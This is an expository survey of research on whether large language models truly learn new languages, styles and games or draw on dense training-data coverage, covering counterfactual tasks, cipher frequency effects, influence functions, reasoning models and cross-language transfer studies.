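# Generalisation across families of tasks in large language models: does learning many languages, styles and games mean a model can learn any new one?

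## What does it mean to ask whether a model can learn any new language, style or game?

A large language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions fit a huge collection of writing and code. These models now write in dozens of programming languages, translate between many human languages, imitate the styles of named authors, and play chess and video games. Each of these abilities covers a *task family*, a set of tasks of one kind that differ in their rules or conventions. For example, Python and Haskell belong to one family, while chess and Go belong to another.

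Breadth within a family invites an inference: the model has learned fifty programming languages, so it can learn a fifty-first. People reason this way about each other, and usually rightly, since somebody who speaks six languages tends to pick up a seventh quickly. For a language model the step needs more care. Written out, it runs:

1. The model writes competently in fifty programming languages.
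2. It does so thanks to an ability to learn programming languages, which it still has.
3. The fifty-first language asks nothing of that ability that the first fifty did not.
4. So the model can learn the fifty-first.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, but a test can overstate a model's ability if the test questions or their answers were in the training data. This is called *contamination*, and it lets the model score well by recall.

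The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A shelf of fifty phrasebooks would also satisfy premise 1. A training procedure acquired the fifty languages by processing an enormous number of files, and the weights of the finished model normally stay fixed while people use it. The rival explanation of the model's breadth is *coverage*, the extent to which the training data already contains a task or close relatives of it. Where coverage is *dense*, most tasks in the family have close relatives in the data, so a model can look versatile while meeting very little that is new to it. This can happen without contamination. Perhaps nobody ever published this exact sorting exercise in the language Lua, but the data contains thousands like it. *General capability* is the ability to acquire a new skill from little information, as opposed to already having the skill.

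Premise 3 fails if the new language differs from the old ones in a way that matters. Popular programming languages borrowed heavily from one another, so fifty of them may count as far fewer than fifty independent examples. The new language may also have less training data than the others. Researchers call a language *low-resource* when little text or code is available for training and *no-resource* when there is almost none. *Esoteric* languages are an extreme case, designed to be strange rather than useful. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands and no words. A task unlike anything in the training data is *out of distribution*, but the term is not very informative unless we specify how the task differs. For example, a sorting exercise in a new language has unfamiliar syntax but uses a familiar algorithm.

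### Three things "can learn" may mean

In the conclusion, "can learn" is ambiguous, because a model can learn at different stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves, either with examples or by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries things and receives a reward for success. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model's weights further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *In-context learning* uses examples or instructions in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, without changing its weights.

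When someone says a model can write a programming language released after its training ended, they may mean that it already has the skill. If the language takes its syntax from Rust and its type system from OCaml, for example, the model may produce working programs on the first request. It doesn't have to learn anything new to do this, because it learned nearly everything it needs from those two established languages during training.

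A different claim is that the model can gain the skill from modest further training. For example, a team might fine-tune it on a few thousand programs in a new programming language, after which the skill is stored in the model's weights and persists. If the model needs as much text for this language as it needed for Python, the fifty languages it learned earlier did not help. If it needs a hundredth as much, that is strong evidence of *transfer*, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another.

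The most demanding claim is that the model gains the skill within one session. A programmer pastes the language's manual and some sample programs into the prompt, then lets the model run the compiler and work from the error messages. Success depends partly on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can run. A model cannot discover that it has misread the manual if it has no compiler to run. Since the weights do not change, the skill is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves notes for the next one.

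One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model could fail to learn the language from a manual but write it fluently after a short round of fine-tuning. Two people could therefore see the same results and disagree about whether the model "can learn" the language.

### Two readings of breadth

The argument that breadth is a sign of adaptability goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model separately for each task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas a person often needs only an instruction and a demonstration or two. Earlier attempts to have language models work this way, from the prompt alone, had done badly, with one scoring 4% on a benchmark of factual questions.

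Brown and colleagues proposed that pretraining on varied text already teaches a model to adapt. A web page may contain a column of sums, or a list of English words with their French equivalents, and a model can predict the tenth line better if it infers the pattern from the first nine. Pretraining includes a vast number of such passages. The paper describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights and builds up skills and pattern recognition. In the inner loop, the model uses these abilities on a single passage with its weights fixed. Brown and colleagues called the inner loop in-context learning and the whole process meta-learning.

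*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested GPT-3 and smaller versions of it on tasks with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), or with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, which suggests that larger models made better use of the demonstrations. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. One interpretation is that broad training gives a model the ability to pick up new tasks.

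But demonstrations can improve a model's score without teaching it anything new. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. Other trivia questions don't usually contain the answer to the one being asked, so the gain of about seven points is unlikely to come from new knowledge. The demonstrations probably clarified what sort of answer would count, and the model drew on facts it had stored in pretraining.

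Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot learning means learning a task from scratch or recognising one from training. They described a range of cases between the two and wrote that GPT-3's place on it probably varied by task. They thought the model likely learned to unscramble words and use invented ones on the spot, but said that its ability to translate must come from pretraining. They also checked for contamination and found that it had little effect on the scores for most of their datasets, but this check cannot show how much the model was recognising tasks from training.

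The sceptical reading is slightly older. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the machine-learning researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to almost any level at a chosen game, and it may still be unable to play another. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a model's skill in fifty programming languages reflects how much data it was trained on, and is little evidence that it could learn a new language efficiently.

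Chollet also ranked kinds of generalisation by how much novelty a system can handle. Local generalisation means handling new instances of a known task, such as another Python exercise. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Learning a fifty-first programming language could require little more than local generalisation if it is a dialect of Python, but considerably more if it is built on an unfamiliar model of computation. Chollet insists that a task should be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who anticipate a task can prepare the system for it.

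His formal measure uses algorithmic information theory, which gauges the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Informally, it comes to this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the practice material leaves for the system to work out. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed less information scores higher.

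Much of the dispute over language models is about the denominator of that fraction. Suppose a model reads the manual for a programming language released last month and then writes the language as well as a human programmer who read the same manual. Someone who counts only the manual will call the two equally quick learners. Chollet's measure also counts whatever pretraining contributed to the solution, as priors if the system under study is the finished model and as experience if it is the untrained network. It counts the programmer's years of practice too. The difference matters to someone trying to predict how the model will cope with a language unlike the first fifty, but not to a company that just wants working code.

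The two readings are partly compatible. Pretraining could give a model a real ability to adapt, and that ability could still fail on tasks too different from the training data. The practical difference between the readings is how far from the training data the ability still works.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that Chollet's approach may tie intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles. This is a fair criticism of the puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, but it applies less to his definition, which leaves the range of tasks open and could cover programming languages or card games.

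### Four kinds of test and what confounds them

Since 2020 researchers have tried to separate learning from coverage in four main ways.

One way to test a model on something new is to look for scarce tasks, members of a family that exist but have left little trace in the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), for instance, sets programming problems in five esoteric languages. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so they can only estimate scarcity, usually from the number of public code repositories on GitHub. The larger problem is that rare languages are often rare for a reason, such as being so hard to use that few people write code in them.

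| | Ordinary design | Strange design |
|---|---|---|
| **Much code to train on** | Python, JavaScript | (practically empty) |
| **Little code to train on** | Gleam, MoonBit | Brainfuck, Whitespace, Unlambda |

Whitespace is a programming language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Comparing a model's performance in Python and Whitespace moves diagonally across this table, because Whitespace is both less familiar to the model and harder in its notation. If the model scores much lower in Whitespace, the cause may be unfamiliarity, the difficulty of the notation, or both, and testing it on more Whitespace problems cannot show which.

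Moving down the left-hand column isolates unfamiliarity much better. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) does this with Gleam and MoonBit, two conventional languages whose stable releases came after the training cutoff of the models studied. It counts about 2,900 repositories for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit, against 155,000 for Haskell, which already ranks as low-resource. Moving along the bottom row isolates difficulty. Sharma and Chopra count 2,028 repositories for Brainfuck, not far from the figure for Gleam, so a large gap in performance between those two on the same problems would suggest that the language's design was responsible. The comparison is rough, because the two papers may not count repositories in the same way. The top right-hand cell would be the most informative, but there is no large body of Brainfuck code to fill it.

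A second approach is to alter the rules of a task that models do well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function whose output depends on both the input and a set of background conditions, and changes only the conditions. For example, 35 plus 26 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, though the procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same. The suite of 11 tasks also includes "ThonPy", a fictional version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions of a task. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals.

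A drop in performance on an altered task counts against the models only if the altered task is no harder in itself, which is difficult to guarantee. A person who has added in base 10 since childhood would also make mistakes in base 9, and few people would conclude that the person had merely memorised addition. A model may also fail because it did not understand the changed rule. Wu and colleagues check for this with simple questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. Altered tasks may also have appeared in the training data. The programming languages MATLAB and R both count from 1, for example, and Wu and colleagues say that they do not try to keep their variants outside the training data.

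Invented tasks are more certain to be new, because a game designed last week cannot be in a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small video games without instructions, includes a rough test of novelty. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games are probably too alike. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), an early trial of the format, compares people and machines only on their first run at a game, so that it measures learning and not memory.

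A newly invented task stops being new to a model once the model has trained on many tasks like it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that developers can have a model generate puzzles in the style of a public benchmark, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process. Millions of such puzzles can densely cover a family of tasks that was originally a test of novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, by design or by accident, to its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of coloured grids that a model receives as numbers. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had met the benchmark's data in training, but it does not show how much of the model's score came from that.

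Invented tasks can also be so easy that a model can succeed without learning their rules. ARC Prize found that blind trial and error could beat some of its preview games. Correct answers on harder tasks may also be weak evidence of learning. Models now score near the maximum on the oldest grid benchmark, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems.

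The remaining approach is to train new models on controlled data instead of testing commercial ones. Researchers choose which members of a family go into the training set, hold others back, and test on those. They can then vary exposure while keeping difficulty fixed, and can fill the empty cell of the table by generating as much text in a strange language as they like. Sharma and Chopra argue that scarcity explains the failures on their own benchmark, but accept that proving it would take an experiment of this kind, with a synthetic mini-language and varied amounts of training on it. These experiments are less realistic, though. The models are usually small and their languages simple, so a failure may reflect the size of the model, and a success may owe a good deal to how regular the artificial family is.

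## Do models do best at what their training data contains most of?

If training data coverage explains a model's breadth, the model should do well on what the data contains often and badly on what it contains rarely, even when the rare item is no harder. The most direct test needs a model whose training data is public, so that researchers can count how often each item appears.

### Common numbers and common names

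Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran this test on arithmetic. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, and counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the 800 gigabytes of English text it was trained on. They then gave the model addition and multiplication problems in which the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They measured the performance gap, which is the model's accuracy on problems whose first number is among the most frequent tenth in the Pile, minus its accuracy on problems whose first number is among the least frequent tenth.

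With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 36% of multiplication problems right, and the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent numbers was 78 points. On addition problems, it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the least frequent numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher when the first number in a multiplication was 24 than when it was 23, although both take the same steps. The gap disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, and with eight examples it was almost perfect. When it converted years to months, its accuracy with eight examples was 45%, and the gap was still about 55 points.

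Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. One likely confounder is that small and round numbers are more common in text and also easier to multiply. The comparison of 23 with 24 controls for size, but it is only one pair.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling the frequencies. They trained small models, with 163 million weights, on natural text mixed with a few sentences stating which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models picked whichever country they had seen more often, so they chose France over Brazil, which is about 15 times its size. This is a reasonable first rule, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often. When the researchers resampled the natural text so that every country appeared about equally often, the bias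 became much weaker, so frequency was a cause here and not just a correlate.

The habit peaked at training step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, after which the models mostly chose by position, for example always naming the first country. When comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models kept choosing by position, but at 0.1% they began to answer correctly. Some of these correct answers may have been memorised, because the comparison sentences had the same wording and covered the same countries as the test. Even late in training, accuracy was higher when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights trained on natural text alone, though not every phase appeared in every task and size.

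### Ciphers with common and rare shifts

Whole tasks also differ in how often they appear in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". There are 25 possible shifts, and anyone who can decode one can in principle decode the rest. But people mostly write about three of them. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

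The researchers gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 100 encoded sentences for each shift, with the size of the shift and an example. It decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded about half with a shift of 13 and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, since 2 lies between 1 and 3. How often each shift appears in C4, a large public collection of web text, explains most of the pattern, but not all of it. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used C4 as a substitute, and its mix of documents may differ.

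McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in other pairs of tasks:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare counterpart | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39% | Use an invented version with "-uv" in place of "-ay" | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
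| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Some of the rare tasks may be slightly harder in themselves, but for the sorting task, sorting numbers serves as a control. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards does not explain its difficulty with reverse alphabetical order.

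When GPT-4 failed at a cipher, it often produced a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This suggests that accuracy depends on how probable the answer is, as well as how common the task is. The researchers tested this by keeping the shift at 13 and varying the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% when they replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order.

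They had predicted this from Bayes' rule, which says how to weigh the possible messages behind a piece of cipher text:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

If a model applies the cipher perfectly, only one message could have produced the cipher text. The first factor is then zero for every other message, so how likely each message was beforehand makes no difference. If the model applies the cipher imperfectly, several messages remain possible, and it tends to produce the more ordinary sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does. They also claim that some tasks are harder than others under the same conditions, not that models are unable to decode rare shifts. Most of their prompts asked for the answer without any working.

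### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues test the same idea with tasks that change a convention but keep the method. Linguistics puzzles that disguise a real language work in a similar way.

Adding 47 and 25 involves the same columns, carrying and single-digit values in base 9 as in base 10. Only the size of the group we carry changes, from ten to nine. In both bases, 7 and 5 make twelve. In base 10, twelve is one ten with two left over, so we write 2, carry 1, and get 72. In base 9, it is one nine with three left over, so we write 3, carry 1, and get 73.

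The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23% in base 9. When prompted to work step by step, it got 98% and 39%. It seemed to understand the notation, since it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. Without step-by-step working, it did much better in base 8 (82%) and base 16 (63%) than in base 11 (38%). Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10, but programmers use 8 and 16, so accuracy tracked how common a base is rather than how close it is to 10. On 53 programming problems where it matters whether a list starts at 0 or 1, GPT-4 solved 82% in ordinary Python and 41% in ThonPy, a fictional version whose lists start at 1.

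These results fit the view that models do best at what their training data contains most of. A general procedure for addition would also have worked in base 9, but much of GPT-4's skill seems to have been specific to base 10.

Wu and colleagues also saw a sign of memorisation in longer sums, because accuracy held up much better in base 10 than in other bases. With step-by-step working, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. The larger drop in base 9 is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because four-digit sums have twice as many columns. A model with a fixed chance of a slip in each column would also fall from 39% to about 15%, since 0.39 squared is 0.15.

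There are better reasons to doubt that the gap proves GPT-4's performance depends on training coverage. People make mistakes in base 9 too. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would overcome this with enough time, but they tested no people, so there is no human gap to compare with GPT-4's. GPT-4 also transferred some of its addition ability to base 9, since it got 23% of the sums right and a random guess would almost never be right. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 88%. Those examples could not have supplied many of the answers, because there are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9. GPT-4 was applying a method, which it either had already or picked up from the examples.

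But the transfer was uneven. When asked whether a chess opening was legal, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time with the usual starting position and 54% with the knights and bishops swapped. Guessing would get 50%.

### Do models draw on answers or on methods?

A frequency effect doesn't show what the model learned from the frequent material. A model might be good at multiplying by 24 because its training data contains many products of 24, or because it contains many demonstrations of how to multiply.

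Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by tracing answers back to training documents, a technique known as *training-data attribution*. The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it, which is impractical for millions of documents. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect instead:

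$$\text{influence of document } x = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the model's error in predicting document x, and f is the log-probability it gives a particular answer. H describes how the slope of the overall training error changes as the weights change. Read from right to left, the formula estimates how the weights would move if x counted slightly more in training, and then how that would change the answer's probability. H is too large to compute exactly for models of this size, so the researchers approximated it.

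They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, which the models worked through step by step. For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

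The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that gave the procedure in code or as a formula. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. The sample also contained some answers. The researchers found intermediate results for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents that ranked outside the top 500 for influence.

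This is good evidence against the crudest version of the coverage reading, in which a model looks up stored answers. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which the training data covers methods. The models had seen many documents on how to find a slope, and Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Documents that influenced answers to one kind of mathematics problem also mostly didn't influence answers to another. A model that learns this way can handle numbers it has never seen together, but it may struggle with a method that its training data rarely or never demonstrates.

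The five million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. If they did, the conclusion might be reversed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They did not trace the influence of fine-tuning data, and they accept that models sometimes retrieve answers that were in their training data.

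### What changed with reasoning models

If models have learned methods, they should do better on rare tasks when they carry out a method in full. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, who ran the cipher experiments, repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, the version OpenAI released in September 2024, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

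The gap between common and rare tasks nearly closed. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. Because scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When o1-preview had to sort words that all began with "i", and so had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it decoded messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well if the message was an ordinary sentence, but did worse on 12, the rarer shift, if the message was unlikely.

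With o1, some of the frequency effect showed up in how much text the model generated instead of in its accuracy. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps but reported how many tokens, or pieces of text, they took up. On acronyms and ciphers, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare version, with almost the same accuracy. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about as many for both versions.

Later results on ciphers are better still. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on all 25 shifts, including o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Given a short instruction and told to think step by step, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting decoded 98.4% of the words. Even if all its errors had fallen on a single shift, it would have decoded 60% of the words with that shift. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 80%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B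 decoded 44%. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 2% on a shift of 2, because each item was one seven-letter word rather than a whole sentence. But a model that could decode only the three famous shifts would score about 12%, so most of the old gap between shifts has gone.

The non-reasoning models also improved without further training when they were given instructions they had written themselves. Chen and colleagues had each model write a strategy for three sample questions, without seeing any answers, and then turn the strategies into a general instruction. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 44% to 61%, and across the largest models the gains tended to be bigger on the less common shifts. The researchers think the instructions may have helped because they spelled out what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the frequency gap arose because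 the models did not use a method they could already describe.

Low scores can also come from the test setup. When the prompt told o3-mini to choose a strategy before solving the problem, its score at the same setting fell from 98% to 25%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, not to failures to decode.

For short mechanical procedures, the 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now. This probably applies to base-9 addition as well, which takes no more steps than decoding a sentence. However, o1-preview still did worse when the answer was unlikely. In the shift-cipher test, it decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Chen and colleagues did not test for this effect in o3-mini, because they used only letter strings that a language model rated as highly probable.

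McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect survived in o1. The model still generates its intermediate steps as probable text, so a likely word can displace the correct one. It may also favour a line of reasoning because the answer at the end looks plausible. They suggest that a component that involves no probabilities, such as one that runs Python code, might remove the problem. A model that can run code can decode a message with a few lines of Python, and the program will work equally well whether or not the message makes sense. But the model still has to write the program, and some programming languages have far more code to learn from than others.

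## How much does training on some languages help with others?

Python and Rust both have loops, lists and functions, so a model that has read a lot of Python may need less Rust to become good at it. If this transfer is strong, a model can do well in a language it has seen little of, and the coverage of its training data explains less of the breadth of its abilities. To measure transfer, researchers have to know how much of the second language the model has already seen, and early work underestimated that amount.

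### Accidental training in other languages

Models trained on English text do surprisingly well on tasks in other languages, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it first seemed, because the training text also contains some of those languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) examined this text in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*. Developers use software to identify and remove foreign pages, but it sometimes misidentifies a page's language. Even when less than 1% of a large collection is foreign, that can come to hundreds of millions of tokens. The models did better in languages that made up more of the training text.

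This is a correlation, and transfer could still explain some of it. English collections probably contain more stray text in languages such as Spanish and German than in Thai, but Spanish and German are also closer to English.

Google's 2022 model PaLM could translate, although its developers had not set out to train it on translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences in its training data, covering at least 44 languages. They then trained smaller models with and without this bilingual material. Removing it made translation substantially worse, but the effect was smaller in larger models. Perhaps larger models can work out how languages correspond from separate texts in each. They may also make better use of any translations that were not removed.

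Researchers can therefore rarely assume that a large model has never been trained on a widely used language. They can still study how much a page of French helps a model learn Spanish.

### What one human language is worth to another

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on this with 774 training runs, using models of up to eight billion weights. To score a pair of languages, they train one model on the target language alone and another on an even mix of the target and a helper language. They note the first model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text, after 42 billion tokens. Then they count how many tokens the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss:

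$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

Here d is the 42 billion tokens and d_bi is the bilingual model's total. Suppose the target is Spanish and the helper is French. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are Spanish, as many as the Spanish-only model needed. The French neither helped nor hurt, so the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, it used a quarter less Spanish, and the score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that French text was as useful for learning Spanish as Spanish text. A negative score means that the French made Spanish harder to learn.

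Most language pairs interfere with each other. The mean score was -0.23 for languages that share a script and -0.39 for those that don't. On the scale above, a model needs about 12% more text in the target language with a helper in the same script than with no helper, and about 20% more with a helper in another script.

The languages that help a given language most are mostly related to it, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. The help often goes in only one direction. French and Spanish help each other about equally, but across all pairs there is almost no correlation between how much one language helps another and how much it is helped in return.

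Longpre and colleagues think a shared script matters mainly because it lets the model reuse tokens. "Nation" is a word in both English and French, for example, so what the model learns about it in one language is available in the other. Sharing a script had a larger effect than sharing a language family, which supports this explanation. But Hebrew was among the five languages that helped most for 11 of the 30 languages, and hardly any other language uses its script, so shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

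Most of these scores are also estimates. The researchers trained bilingual models only for pairs among ten widely used languages. They predicted the other scores from how a multilingual model's loss in one language changed when they trained it further on another. The predictions fit the measured pairs well, but all ten languages have plenty of text, so the finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language is less certain than the results for French and Spanish.

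The scores also depend on the setup. They rise with model size, because a larger model has more room for both languages, and they fall as training goes on. The score also penalises the helper language for taking up half of the training time. That is right for developers who are short of computing power, but many languages have little text, and their developers would gladly use extra computation if a helper language let the model learn more from it.

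### What more languages cost

Researchers call the loss of quality from adding languages to a model of fixed size the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to it, using models trained on up to 50 languages in equal shares:

$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. They found φ = 0.11, which means that each added language uses up some of the model's capacity. They also found ψ = -0.04, which means that transfer between languages slightly reduces the text each one needs as more are added.

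The formula shows what it takes to serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. The alternative is to train four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages:

| Compared with the original model | One larger model | Four separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in total | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| Text per language | 0.68 times | the same |
| Text in total | 2.7 times | 4 times |
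| Training computation | 3.8 times | 4 times |

The computation row is roughly the product of weights and total text. Transfer saves only about 4% of the computation, because the model needs less text but has to be larger. It also reduces the text needed in each language by about a third, which is a much more valuable saving for languages with little text. The combined model needs only 1.4 times the weights for four times the languages, which suggests that it stores much of what it learns once rather than separately for each language.

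Longpre and colleagues also compared two ways to build a model for a single language: training from scratch, and continuing to train a model already trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. With two billion weights, the multilingual model stayed ahead until both had trained on between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language and not counting the original trillion. After that, the model trained from scratch was better. The multilingual model's early advantage didn't all come from transfer between languages, because about 1.4% of the original trillion tokens, or 14 billion, were already in the target language for most of the languages tested, and 5% for English.

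### Transfer between programming languages

Programming languages have fewer words than human ones and borrow more openly from each other, so we might expect more transfer. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between seven of them: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. They trained one model on two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language, and another on a single pass over the same tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. If the second model predicts unseen code in the first language better, adding the second language helped more than repeating the first.

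Replacing a second pass over one programming language's data with data from another language usually lowered the loss on the first language. Java gained most, with a loss 20.5% lower when paired with C#, which has similar syntax and standard libraries and also organises programs into objects. JavaScript's loss fell by about 5% with TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type labels added. Six of the seven languages gained from every partner. The exception was Python, which Java helped slightly and the other five slightly hurt, although Python helped all six other languages.

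These results look much better than those for human languages, but they come from an easier test. Longpre and colleagues test whether a helper language reduces the amount of target-language text a model needs, whereas Yang and colleagues test whether it helps more than training again on text the model has already seen. New Java code might have helped more than either C# or the second pass, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

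A weak baseline may also explain part of the Java result. Java gained between 6% and 20.5% from its partner languages, while the gains for other languages were mostly below 5%. All six Java figures appear to use the same Java-only run as their baseline, so if that run went badly, all six gains would be overstated.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether a model can connect two programming languages it has never seen side by side. They built a collection of equivalent programs in which every pair matched Python with another language. In one version, they placed each program next to its translation in the same document, and in the other they shuffled the programs. They tested the models on 50 hand-translated programs, including translations between languages that were never paired, such as Java to Go.

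Models trained on paired documents predicted the translations better, even in the 30 directions without Python. The researchers suggest that Python acts as a bridge, so that the model in effect goes from Java to Python to Go. They did not look inside the models to check, and the model may instead represent what a program does in a form not specific to any language. The shuffled models could also translate to some extent, but their training data still contained the same programs in several languages, much as PaLM's training data contained accidental translations.

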